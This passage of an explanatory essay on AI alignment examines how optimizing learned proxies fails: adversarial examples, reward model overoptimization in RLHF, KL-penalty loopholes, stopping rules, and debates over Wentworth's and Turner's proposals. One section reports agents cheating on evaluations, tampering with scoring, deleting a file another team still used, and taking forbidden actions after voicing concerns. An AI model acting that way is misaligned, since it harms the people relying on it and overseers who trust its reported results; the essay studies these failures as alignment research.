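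Errors can be this rare and this close because of the geometry of high-dimensional spheres. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, with any direction chosen as north, a random point is typically about 1/√n north or south of the equator. For n = 500 that distance is 0.045, so nearly the whole surface is close to the equator. Errors are as far as possible from everything else when they all form a cap around the north pole. Even then, the edge of a cap containing 1% of the surface is only 0.10 from the equator, so most points are close to an error. On an ordinary circle, the average distance to an arc containing 1% of the points would be about 1.25.

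The table shows the largest possible average distance to the nearest error, calculated from Gilmer and colleagues' formula for 500 dimensions. This limit applies to any classifier, regardless of how it was trained.

| Share of points misclassified | Greatest possible average distance to an error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.21 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.23 |
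| 1 in 100 billion billion | 0.41 |

Doubling the distance from its value at a 1% error rate requires making errors about 6,000 times rarer. In this setting, then, reducing the error rate does very little to keep a search from finding the errors that remain.

A simpler network learned a concept of the inner sphere that was wrong in most directions but still passed every ordinary test. The network learns 500 axes and a weight for each. To classify a point, it squares the point's coordinate along each axis, multiplies each square by that axis's weight, and adds up the results. If the total is below 1, it assigns the point to the inner sphere. It classifies every point correctly only if all 500 weights are between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors in 20 million tests, but at least 325 of its weights were outside that range.

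Random points don't reveal this because each one spreads its length over all 500 coordinates. The squares of an inner point's coordinates add up to 1, so its total is an average of the weights. Weights that are too high and too low cancel, and if the average is about 0.8, the point gets the right label. But optimization can find an inner point that lies on a single axis, where the total is just that axis's weight. If that weight is 1.2, the label is wrong.

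A concept can lack most of its dimensions without anyone noticing. Gilmer and colleagues calculate that a classifier could ignore 62% of 2,000 coordinates and still make only about one error in 100 trillion, which no realistic number of random tests would detect. The ignored coordinates correspond to the missing feature in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

More training does not always eliminate errors. The simple network found a perfect solution when trained on 50 million points. But when Gilmer and colleagues started it from a perfect solution and continued ordinary training, its average performance improved while its worst errors grew, and within 1,000 steps a search could find misclassified points again. Ordinary training rewards confidence on typical points, and this network could become more confident on them by getting very rare points wrong.

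Other methods do better on this task, so the errors come from how the networks learn and are not inevitable. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a classifier that compares distances between points and, after modest training, makes almost no errors, even under attack. A person would need far fewer than a million examples to notice that every point is either 1 or 1.3 from the centre.

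Real photographs are also less constrained than points on a sphere. For a collection of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of digits, yet the nearest error is on average 6.59 away from a digit. An actual network misclassified 0.7% of digits, and its nearest errors were only 1.3 away. Errors could therefore be moved much further away without becoming rarer, and adversarial training has done some of this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep-learning theory, treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry. It says that the result doesn't prove robust image recognition impossible and probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

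### Where images are a poor guide to values

The adversarially trained classifiers are a real example of a mismatch that stays fairly harmless under a strong search. However, their designers knew in advance about a huge set of changes that make no difference, since a faint change to a photograph of a cat leaves it a photograph of a cat. This gave them correct labels for any number of altered pictures without anyone having to label each one. A designer working with human values would lack this advantage.

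Unlike images, plans have no clear measure of a small change. Moving the decimal point in a drug dose barely changes a plan's text but may kill the patient, while rewording the whole plan may make no important difference. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* raises a related objection. To train a concept of value to withstand a superintelligent search, designers would have to allow for nearly anything the search might do, and people would have to judge strange situations one by one. This would be slow, and people's judgements might have adversarial examples too.

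Gaziv and colleagues' result makes that last concern concrete, because a search that targeted a network also changed what people saw. This hardly matters for pictures, since a picture is of a cat if everyone who looks carefully sees a cat. But a plan can look excellent to everyone who examines it and still turn out badly. So even if a learned concept of value matched human approval perfectly, its highest-scoring plan might have earned that score by being persuasive.

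Classifiers may also make the problem look worse than it is. They learn from still pictures and answer at once, without a chance to look again if something seems odd. A system that also learned from sound, touch and the results of its own actions would have more evidence about what a cat is, so patterns in the pixels might mislead it less and its concept of a cat could be much closer to ours. This would help less with values, because people disagree about values far more than about cats, and more sensory data wouldn't show who is right.

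## Language models trained against a learned model of human preferences

Chatbot developers already optimize against a learned version of a human concept. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read pairs of answers from a language model and pick the better one in each. The developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. Then they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model. The reward model's concept of what people prefer is a proxy for the true goal, which is what people actually prefer.

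A reward model gives every answer a number, and the standard formula for turning two scores into a prediction is

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When the reward model scores one answer a point higher than another, it predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer the higher-scoring answer. A three-point lead means a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit people's recorded choices. But people compared only answers that an ordinary language model had written, so their choices do little to constrain the scores of answers that only a strong search would find.

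### Two small networks

Evan Hubinger and Peter Schmidt-Nielsen tried the same arrangement on a very small scale, with one network as the true goal and a second that learned to imitate it. They were responding to a question from Scott Garrabrant, one of the two researchers who described the four kinds of Goodhart effect. Garrabrant suspected that human approval is a good guide when people sample many plans and keep one they like, but a bad guide when a search has adjusted a plan step by step to win approval.

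Both networks had three hidden layers of ten neurons. The experimenters first trained the "true" network on 1,023 random points, because untrained networks were so smooth that imitating them was too easy. They then trained the proxy network on the true network's values at only 50 points. They drew a million random inputs and made a second set by moving each input through 50 steps of gradient search on the proxy. They compared inputs from the two sets whose proxy scores matched to within about 0.01.

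At equal proxy scores, the inputs from gradient search fairly consistently scored worse on the true network. So the search method can matter as well as the proxy score it reaches. This may be because an imperfect copy has narrow peaks of error with broad slopes around them. Random inputs seldom land on such a peak, but a gradient search can climb to it from anywhere on the slope.

The result reversed when the experimenters trained the proxy to match the true network's slopes at the sampled points instead of its values. A proxy with the right slopes leads a gradient search in the right direction even where its values are wrong. Slopes also carry more information than single values, so part of the improvement may come from the proxy being a better copy overall. The experiment used only ten repetitions with tiny networks and an arbitrary goal, so it is weak evidence about language models, but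 it suggests that the damage depends on which aspects of the goal the proxy copies well.

### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a similar design with language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable settings) in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They treated the gold model's score as the true goal, which they could compute for any answer.

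They applied optimization pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n answers, and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. Reinforcement learning gradually changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

To measure how far each method had moved from the original model, they used the KL divergence. For each answer, take the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become, then average over the answers that the new model gives. For best-of-n sampling this comes to ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 for 100 answers and 10 for 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the change in the average gold score:

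best-of-n sampling: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β differ between reward models. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it also fit results for up to 60,000.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25, values chosen here only to make the arithmetic easy. The gold score is in standard deviations above the original model's average.

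| Answers compared | d | Change in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.38 |

The peak is at d = α/2β and has height α²/4β. Here, d is 2, or about 147 answers, and the height is 1. Most of the gain comes from the first ten answers. The loss after the peak is slow, and two thirds of the gain remains at 60,000 answers. The formula reaches zero at about 24 million answers and then falls without limit, but that is far beyond the range of the experiment. The proxy score rises throughout.

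These curves are averages, and the results for single questions are less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy picked "A sponge" from ten answers, with a gold score of 0.48. From 100 answers it picked a sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000 it picked an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model therefore scored the pothole answer above the sponge, though few people would prefer it.

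Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model, and that there is a further gap between preference labels and what people want. As an example, they cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

If the proxy's errors were independent noise from a bell curve, the average gold score could only rise with the proxy score. The average gold score fell, so Gao and colleagues think extremal Goodhart is mostly responsible. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy might learn to reward length, and the search would then produce answers far longer than anyone wants.

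Overoptimization also occurs in direct alignment algorithms, which train the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits the results of these algorithms, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

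### Larger reward models and more comparisons

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. Even a modest fall greatly increases how much search is safe. In the example above, lowering β from 0.25 to 0.2 raises the peak by a quarter and moves it from about 150 answers to about 1,400.

Training reward models on more comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models did little better than guessing. Showing a reward model the same comparisons four times made no difference, but using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially.

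There was also weak evidence that reward models that predicted new choices equally well would withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. If this holds, ordinary accuracy is a better guide to robustness for reward models than it was for image classifiers.

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and prove that

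average gain in quality ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

Here K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given question. The bound on data holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the comparisons give no information about the rest. The best of N draws from a bell curve is on average at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean, so even perfect use of the data can't gain more than that.

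Optimizing beyond about K = ln(pM) therefore gains little and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. For best-of-n sampling, K is roughly ln n − 1, so the useful number of answers grows at most in proportion to the number of comparisons. The gain that Aouad and colleagues could guarantee grows more slowly, with √M in place of M. Developers would therefore need between ten and a hundred times as much data to make good use of ten times as many answers. Similarly, for two learners with nearly the same concept, a search ten times larger required disputed cases to be ten times rarer.

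They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The language model wrote 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached grew in line with √(ln M). At that rate, achieving the same improvement again would mean raising M to about 1.2 billion comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and would lower that figure to 150 million. Returns to data diminish very quickly in both cases. The pattern persisted when the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the labels.

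These experiments concern optimization at inference time, when a finished model answers a question. Aouad and colleagues mention two ways other researchers have tried to make such optimization safer: scoring each answer with several reward models, and marking down answers whose scores are uncertain. Both can reduce overoptimization, but Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that using several reward models does not eliminate it, probably because models trained on similar data can share the same errors.

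### Why a small average error is not enough

A developer can measure a reward model's average error on new answers, and would like a small error to mean that optimizing against the model is safe. The relevant loss is regret, the true reward people lose because the system optimized the reward model instead of the true goal.

A small enough error limits the regret. Suppose the average error is ε, and every possible answer makes up at least a fraction s of the test distribution.

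1. The optimizer picks answer A, although B is truly the best.
2. It picked A because the reward model scores A at least as high as B. So the reward model must overrate A, underrate B, or both.
3. The errors on A and B together are therefore at least as large as the regret.
4. Each of these errors counts towards the average with a weight of at least s, so together they can't exceed ε/s. The regret can't exceed ε/s either.

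But s is extremely small for language models. An answer of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 32,000 can take more than 10^450 forms. Some of them must have a share below 10^−450, so no achievable error gives a useful limit. A small average error can still allow a large failure. The earlier proxy that overrates one option in 100,000 by 20 points has an average error of only 0.0002, but an optimizer that can choose any option will always choose an overrated one.

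In 2024 Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved two general results. A low enough test error in the reward model guarantees low regret, but for any fixed error, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret. They call the combination of low error and high regret an error-regret mismatch. Its main cause is that optimization changes which answers the system gives, so the test data no longer represent them well.

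Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, as summarized by Aouad and colleagues, showed that a system trained on the best-fitting reward model can fail where one trained on a pessimistic version succeeds. The pessimistic version assumes the worst case that the data allow. Its guarantee requires the data to cover the relevant answers well enough, so collecting data on those answers would help.

Limiting the optimizer also helps. If no answer becomes more than 100 times as likely as before, the average error grows at most a hundredfold, for the same reason that a quantilizer's risk is limited. In the example, it would rise from 0.0002 to at most 0.02. Chatbot developers usually limit the KL divergence instead.

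### A charge for straying from the original model

In RLHF, developers commonly train the language model to maximize

average reward − λ × KL divergence from the original model

The second term is the KL penalty, weighted by λ. It is meant to keep the model's answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on. But the penalty depends on an average, which can stay low even when a few very rare answers become enormously more likely.

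Kwa and colleagues proved that this loophole is serious if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail. Suppose the chance that the original model gives an answer with a score above t is 1/t³. The new model gives such answers a fraction 1/t of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Each choice of t raises the average score by about 1.5, since the answers become rarer as fast as their scores grow. The KL divergence is another matter:

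- With t = 100, it is about 0.08.
- With t = 1,000, it is about 0.013, although these answers have become a million times as likely.
- With t = 1,000,000, it is about 0.00003.

The KL penalty shrinks towards zero while the gain in average score stays the same. If the high scores are errors, the true reward hardly changes, because nearly all the answers are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues proved that when scores have a heavy tail, the average score can be made arbitrarily high with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If scores instead follow a standard normal distribution, raising the average by 1.5 requires a KL divergence of at least 1.125.

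The favorable result for light-tailed, independent errors also holds for training with the penalty, where the true reward rises without limit as the penalty's weight λ falls.

The first proof shows that very bad solutions exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think failure is likely if developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. A system that has reached the target can still raise its score by making its rare errors more extreme, and it can offset the added divergence by neglecting quality.

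To test whether real reward models have heavy-tailed scores, they examined one model with 1.4 billion parameters and another, called Starling, with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 random strings, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The scores looked light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random strings, which were ambiguous.

Random samples contain few extreme cases, so the researchers also searched for strings that Starling scores highly. The highest-scoring string got 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for the chatbot's answers, but the chatbot was extremely unlikely to write it. If the chatbot gave that answer 1% of the time, its average score would rise by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. Picking the highest-scoring of 1.7 million ordinary answers would produce the same divergence and raise the average score far more.

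So Starling showed no sign of the enormous, easily reached scores that the proof requires. This is decent evidence about two fairly small reward models, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings, and a light tail in the scores suggests, but does not prove, a light tail in the errors.

Light-tailed errors alone would not explain why the gold score fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues favor the explanation that the errors depend on the true reward, because answers that the proxy greatly overrates tend to have features people dislike. They also think Gao and colleagues' reward models may have had heavier tails than the ones Kwa and colleagues measured.

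In Gao and colleagues' own experiments, models trained with the KL penalty had higher proxy scores at any given KL divergence than models trained without it, but no higher gold scores. The penalty only made the gold score stop changing sooner, as stopping the training early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the details of their training set-up.

### Stopping before the decline

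Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when to stop optimizing. They describe a system's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation. Total reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in which reward rises fastest. The angle between two directions measures how different the two reward functions are. The possible behaviours form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces.

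1. Optimization starts inside the solid and moves straight in the proxy's direction. If the true direction is less than 90° away, the true reward rises too.
2. At a face, the path can't continue straight, so it turns and slides along the face. It now makes some angle φ with the proxy's direction.
3. If the true direction is at most θ away from the proxy's, it is at most φ + θ away from the path. The true reward is therefore certain to rise as long as φ + θ is below 90°.
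4. On the sliding path, the proxy rises at cos φ times its original rate. The condition in step 3 is the same as cos φ being greater than sin θ, so the rule is to stop once the proxy's rate of increase falls below sin θ times the original.

If θ is 30°, for instance, optimization should stop when a given amount of change in behaviour raises the proxy less than half as much as it did at first. Each new face bends the path further from the proxy's direction, so the risk of a decline grows as optimization continues.

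Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, such as grids in which an agent has to reach a corner. They made proxies by blending the true reward with an unrelated one in different proportions. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but using it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type of world, because the rule has to allow for the worst true reward within the angle θ. The loss was smaller when θ was small.

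This is a partial answer to Maier and colleagues, who argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. A designer who knows an upper limit on the angle θ can find a safe stopping point from the proxy alone. But if the true angle exceeds that limit, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result may be as bad as with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or from expert judgements of the true reward. That seems workable for a narrow task but is much harder for a general concept of human preferences, because the estimate would have to hold for behaviour that no expert has seen.

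### Whether stronger models exploit gaps more

In current results, the strongest models don't cheat most, which suggests that capability alone doesn't determine how much systems exploit gaps in their instructions. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, cheated in 0.8% of runs, and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

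*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios that counts actions such as tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs.

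These companies train their models differently, so the ranking doesn't show how capability alone affects cheating. A strong model may cheat rarely because its developers trained it not to, even though it could find more loopholes than a weaker one. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published cheating rates from its cybersecurity tests, where cheating meant breaking an explicit rule or going outside the scope of the task. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives the figures for three OpenAI models: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 475 runs per model, differences this small could be due to chance, so they show no clear trend within one company. AISI thinks cheating depends largely on how developers train a model, not just on its capability. Its rates are lower bounds, because the automated monitor may have missed some cheating.

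Cheating on a task is also different from overoptimizing a reward model. NIST, the US standards institute, traces cheating to training tasks with unintended solutions that earn a high reward. A model that has learned to look for such solutions may still understand the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took them anyway. Its concept of what was allowed seems to have been accurate, so correcting it would not have helped. A model that never breaks a rule could also give answers that a faulty reward model overrates.

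AISI warns that even a low, constant rate of cheating could do more harm as models become more capable, since stronger models may find ways to cheat that are harder to detect and more damaging.

Gao and colleagues tested the effect of capability on overoptimization more directly. They optimized language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both. So the larger model did not exploit the reward model more, at least over this narrow range of sizes. Neither model could deliberately manipulate the reward model, and Gao and colleagues caution that their curves may not hold for systems that can.

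## Pointing an AI at its own learned concept of human values

Human feedback does little to constrain a reward model's scores for unusual answers. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth suggests that an AI that has learned to predict the world may already have a concept of human values, in which case feedback would only have to pick out that concept.

### From prediction to a goal

In the first of the plan's two stages of learning, a network learns only to predict its data. Wentworth argues that it will probably form a concept of "human" for the same reason that it forms one of "tree". The information in such a concept divides roughly into parts, and values are part of the concept of "human" in much the way that branching patterns are part of the concept of "tree". Wentworth thinks networks can learn a simple concept of human values even if evolution produced those values as a jumble of rules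 of thumb, because trees are just as messy inside and networks still learn a simple concept of them. Wentworth gives a 70% chance that a broad class of predictors would end up with a simple representation of human values.

In the second stage, another learner trains on feedback about what people want, and it can use everything the first network has learned. The feedback is a proxy, since raters make mistakes and approve of things that only look good. The learner could predict the feedback by modelling the raters, including their mistakes. Or it could use the concept of human values that the first network already learned and treat the mistakes as noise. The second method is much simpler, so the learner may settle on it if the feedback is too poor to reveal how the raters go wrong.

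One reviewer of the essay compares this to someone who doesn't speak your language pointing at two power outlets in turn. You would assume they meant "power outlets" rather than "places you shouldn't touch with a screwdriver".

The feedback has to be good enough to single out human values but not good enough to reveal the raters' habits. Wentworth warns that there may be no feedback that meets both conditions. The essay gives no figures, but a simple model shows what this depends on. Suppose the learner weighs how well each explanation fits the labels against how many bits it takes to describe. Suppose also that the raters' verdicts differ from true human values in 1% of cases, and that describing their habits takes 100 bits more than using the concept of human values the AI has already learned. The learner also has to tell human values apart from a million other concepts, each of which differs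 from human values in a fifth of cases.

| Labels reversed by noise | Labels needed to single out human values | Labels after which the raters' habits fit better |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 40 | about 3,900 |
| 40% | about 850 | about 85,000 |

Noisier labels raise both limits by the same factor, so in this model they don't make it any easier to land between them. The difficulty depends on how rarely the raters are wrong and how hard their habits are to describe. A network that predicts people well may already have a concept of what raters approve of. If describing that concept took only 5 extra bits, the upper limit with 10% noise would fall from 3,900 labels to about 200.

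More data can therefore make this plan fail. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, where the labeller's verdicts were the true goal, more comparisons made a reward model safer to optimize. In this plan, the labeller is the source of the error. Wentworth conceded in the discussion that the plan fails if the learner reaches the best solution to its training task, because that solution is to model the feedback process.

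Wentworth expected most training objectives to fail, but thought developers might find a working one by trying many and keeping the systems that seem to do what people want. The main danger is that this also selects for systems that only appear to. Wentworth gave the second stage a 10–20% chance of success if the first one works. Multiplying by the first stage's 70% chance gives 7–14%, and the essay's overall estimate is about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

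A learner could also pick out exactly the concept that people call "human values" and still have a bad goal. The same reviewer points out that people use the term in contradictory ways. An AI that maximized human values as the average YouTube video uses the term might produce a lot of performative virtue and little that makes the world better. The reviewer compares this with what an ideal philosopher would conclude after very long reflection, but admits being unable to recognize that concept even from ten examples.

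### Setting the target directly

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth proposed to skip the feedback. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained network. With good enough tools for it, developers could carry out what Wentworth calls "Just Retarget the Search":

1. Find the AI's internal concept for the intended target, such as human values or what the user intends.
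2. Find the part of the AI that searches for ways to reach a goal.
3. Rewire that part so that its goal is the concept from step 1.

This would remove one of the main worries about training, that an AI might learn a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. Developers would still have to choose the target, and the approach assumes that the AI has a usable concept of that target and a search process that works for any goal.

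Step 1 is hard because nobody knows what kind of object to look for. In an interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth points out that biologists have simple models of how *E. coli* swims towards sugar, but no method for extracting a goal from even a bacterium's low-level workings. He expects developers would have to write the target in the AI's own system of concepts instead of finding it ready-made. The 2022 essay tentatively suggests that "user intention" would be easier to express this way than "human values".

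The alignment researcher Rohin Shah doubts the assumption about search. No computer can compare 10^100 plans, so a capable system might compare ten, or a million, and most of the selection would happen earlier, when it decides which plans to consider. Changing the goal used for the final choice would not change that earlier selection. Another commenter gives the example of a chess engine retargeted to have as many pawns as possible. Its tables of solved endgames would be useless, because they are only about winning.

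Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend on the surroundings, not the goal. In a maze, for instance, the straight-line distance is a useful first estimate of how far away any destination is. People also seem able to retarget their own search. Wentworth's examples are tasks a colleague had at work, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. Shah came to accept that a system could be built the way Wentworth describes, but still expected real systems to depend much more on habits tuned to their training.

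If Shah is right, an exact match between the AI's concept and the human one isn't enough. A retargeted system could have a perfect concept of human values and still choose among plans that its old habits generated.

### How exact the match has to be

Wentworth doesn't quantify this, but both essays set a high standard. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* says that if developers aim a superintelligence at "not-quite-the-right-target", it is "game over". Wentworth therefore doesn't recommend the current method for a superintelligence, and would prefer a target that isn't catastrophic when slightly wrong, for example one that leaves the AI willing to accept correction. Wentworth thinks the method is probably good enough for moderately intelligent systems.

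In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth expects people to use the first aligned AI to help align later ones, and thinks errors could grow at each step. For example, a system that tries to look like it is doing what people want would design a successor that is even better at deceiving them. Wentworth concludes that "basically perfect" alignment, meaning an AI that really pursues a basically correct model of human values, is much safer than alignment that only avoids immediate disaster.

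The example is convincing for an AI with the wrong kind of goal, but the argument is weaker for an AI whose concept of human values is only slightly off. Such an AI would try to give its successor exactly the same concept, since any other would serve its goals less well. If every generation succeeded, the error would stay the same size. But each successor would be a stronger optimizer, so it could find cases of the error that its parent couldn't reach. Copying mistakes are a separate risk. If each system kept 99% of what its parent had right and no later system recovered what was lost, half would be gone after 69 generations.

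### Whether there are any near misses

If hardly any concepts are very close to human values, a learner will have either the right concept or one so different that testers would notice. When a reader asked why the second learner wouldn't pick some other concept that fitted the feedback better, Wentworth replied that natural abstractions are "quite discrete", with few very close together, but wasn't yet ready to write out the reasons.

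*Natural Abstractions* illustrates the discreteness claim with a rotating gear. One learner might track the gear's speed and temperature. Another might track only a mixture, such as the speed plus some multiple of the temperature. Gradually changing the multiple gives endless slightly different concepts. According to the claim, real learners use speed and temperature and practically never use the mixtures.

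A good reason to expect this is that a learner can predict more by tracking speed and temperature separately than by tracking a mix of them. Suppose it tracks only a gear's speed in turns per second plus a hundredth of its temperature in kelvins. A gear that turns 10 times a second at 300 K and one that turns 9 times a second at 400 K both give a total of 13. From the total alone, the learner can't predict how fast the next gear in the machine will turn, which depends only on speed, or whether the gear will burn someone's hand, which depends only on temperature. Most of the things a learner needs to predict depend on one or the other.

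The example also shows why near misses would be dangerous. If someone wanted a fast gear and gave an optimizer this mixture as its target, heating the gear by 200 K would score as well as two extra turns per second, so the optimizer would do whichever was easier.

However, nobody has proved the claim. The mathematics of natural abstractions identifies all the information that many parts of a system share, but doesn't divide it into separate concepts. The gear's speed and temperature can both be measured from any small patch of it, but so can any mixture of the two. A learner that tracked two different mixtures instead could calculate the speed and temperature exactly, so the two pairs are equivalent under the theorem about natural latents. *Natural Abstractions* therefore recommends judging the claim by intuition and evidence, not by the theorems.

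There may be more concepts similar to "human values" than to "gear". Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that people use "human values" for many concepts, which belong to different ways of talking about people. If one of these is natural, nearly all of them probably are, and there might even be no sharp boundaries between them. The structure of the world would then largely narrow the choice to the right concept, but developers would still have to choose their examples carefully and set a higher standard for good results.

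*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that some abstractions are more natural than others, because more learners favour them and represent them more simply. The first reviewer of *Alignment By Default* similarly argues that anyone can form the concept "head or thumb but not any other body part", but it would hardly ever come to mind. The reply to Steiner suggests that the most natural concept of values is a minimal one that captures what the various versions share, and that optimizing it would be safe.

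The reply gives no argument for that last step, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is a reason to doubt it. A concept that keeps only what all versions of human values share leaves out anything found in only some of them. A strong optimizer would sacrifice whatever was left out that competes for resources with what the concept keeps.

Even if natural abstractions are sparse, with few intermediate concepts between them, two distinct ones can agree in almost every ordinary case. What is good for people and what people approve of are separate concepts, but a test on everyday examples would seldom distinguish them. Wentworth accepted something close to this, expecting that if the feedback consisted of what people call ethical on Twitter, the nearest natural concept would be about social signalling rather than values.

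### An agent that doesn't look for its own highest rating

So far we have assumed that the AI searches for whatever its concept of human values rates highest. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in a series of essays in 2022 that this is a bad way to build an agent and that a good agent wouldn't search this way. If he is right, premise 2 of the original argument fails, and the concept wouldn't have to withstand such a search.

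Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard. One cares only about how highly she would rate each plan. As this child gets cleverer, it finds out that she has a crush on the gym teacher and rates plans higher if they involve spending time near the gym. Eventually it finds plans that have nothing to do with work but get an enormous rating because they exploit a flaw in her judgement. The other child cares about working hard. It has no reason to look for flaws in anyone's judgement, because exploiting them wouldn't get any work done.

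Turner considers the first design hopeless even for simple goals such as planting flowers, and is about 95% confident that nobody will train a judge that can withstand an equally intelligent agent.

For the second design, Turner describes values as a large collection of influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. Someone who values candy might have thousands of these influences, such as reaching for candy when it is in view or planning a trip to get some when hungry. Removing one, such as salivating at the word "candy", wouldn't stop the person from valuing candy. Two people can also value the same thing without having identical concepts of it. If one diamond fanatic prefers pink diamonds and another prefers white ones, Turner expects both to make diamonds however intelligent they become.

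A thoughtful agent would also avoid situations that might fool it. Suppose an AI that wants diamonds considers simulating a superintelligence, which could persuade it that a worthless plan would make many diamonds. The AI can predict that running the simulation would lead to few real diamonds, so it works on its manufacturing methods instead. Turner accepts that the AI will sometimes overrate a plan by accident, as people do, but doesn't expect it to search for the plan it overrates most.

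### Replies from those who expect a strong search anyway

Shah replies that a useful AI's plans must have been strongly selected for something, however the AI works internally. An AI that considers only two or three plans isn't safe for that reason alone, because something had to select those plans. If training gave the AI slightly wrong values, those values would direct the selection. The mother might get a child who values challenges instead of hard work, and signs up for harder and harder courses while getting worse and worse grades. An AI meant to make diamonds might have been rewarded at times for pictures of diamonds, or for making pretty, transparent rocks, and might later fill the universe with clear quartz.

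Alignment researcher Steven Byrnes adds that an agent avoids only what it considers a mistake. If an AI's concept of diamonds includes quartz, making quartz is an excellent plan by the AI's standards, even though its programmer would say it had exploited an error.

Turner and Shah have different errors in mind. The person who no longer salivates at the word "candy" has lost one influence out of thousands, and the rest still lead to candy. The AI that counts quartz as diamond has a concept that wrongly includes something easier to make than diamond. In the tree-planting example, the first error is like planting a forest without palms, and the second is like filling the county with plastic trees. Turner's argument gives good reason to think that many errors of the first kind are benign and that an agent won't deliberately deceive itself, but it doesn't protect against a concept that wrongly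 includes something easy to make.

Turner's own rough sketch of a diamond-making agent includes a fair amount of search. The agent starts with an empty plan, generates five changes, and adopts one if it predicts that the change will lead to more diamonds. It repeats this until it can't find an improvement. Many small improvements can add up to a strong search, as they did in gradient ascent on image classifiers. How far this search would go depends mostly on the model that generates the changes. If that model generates only ordinary changes, the agent will stay among ordinary plans, with much the same safety and limits as a cautious quantilizer.

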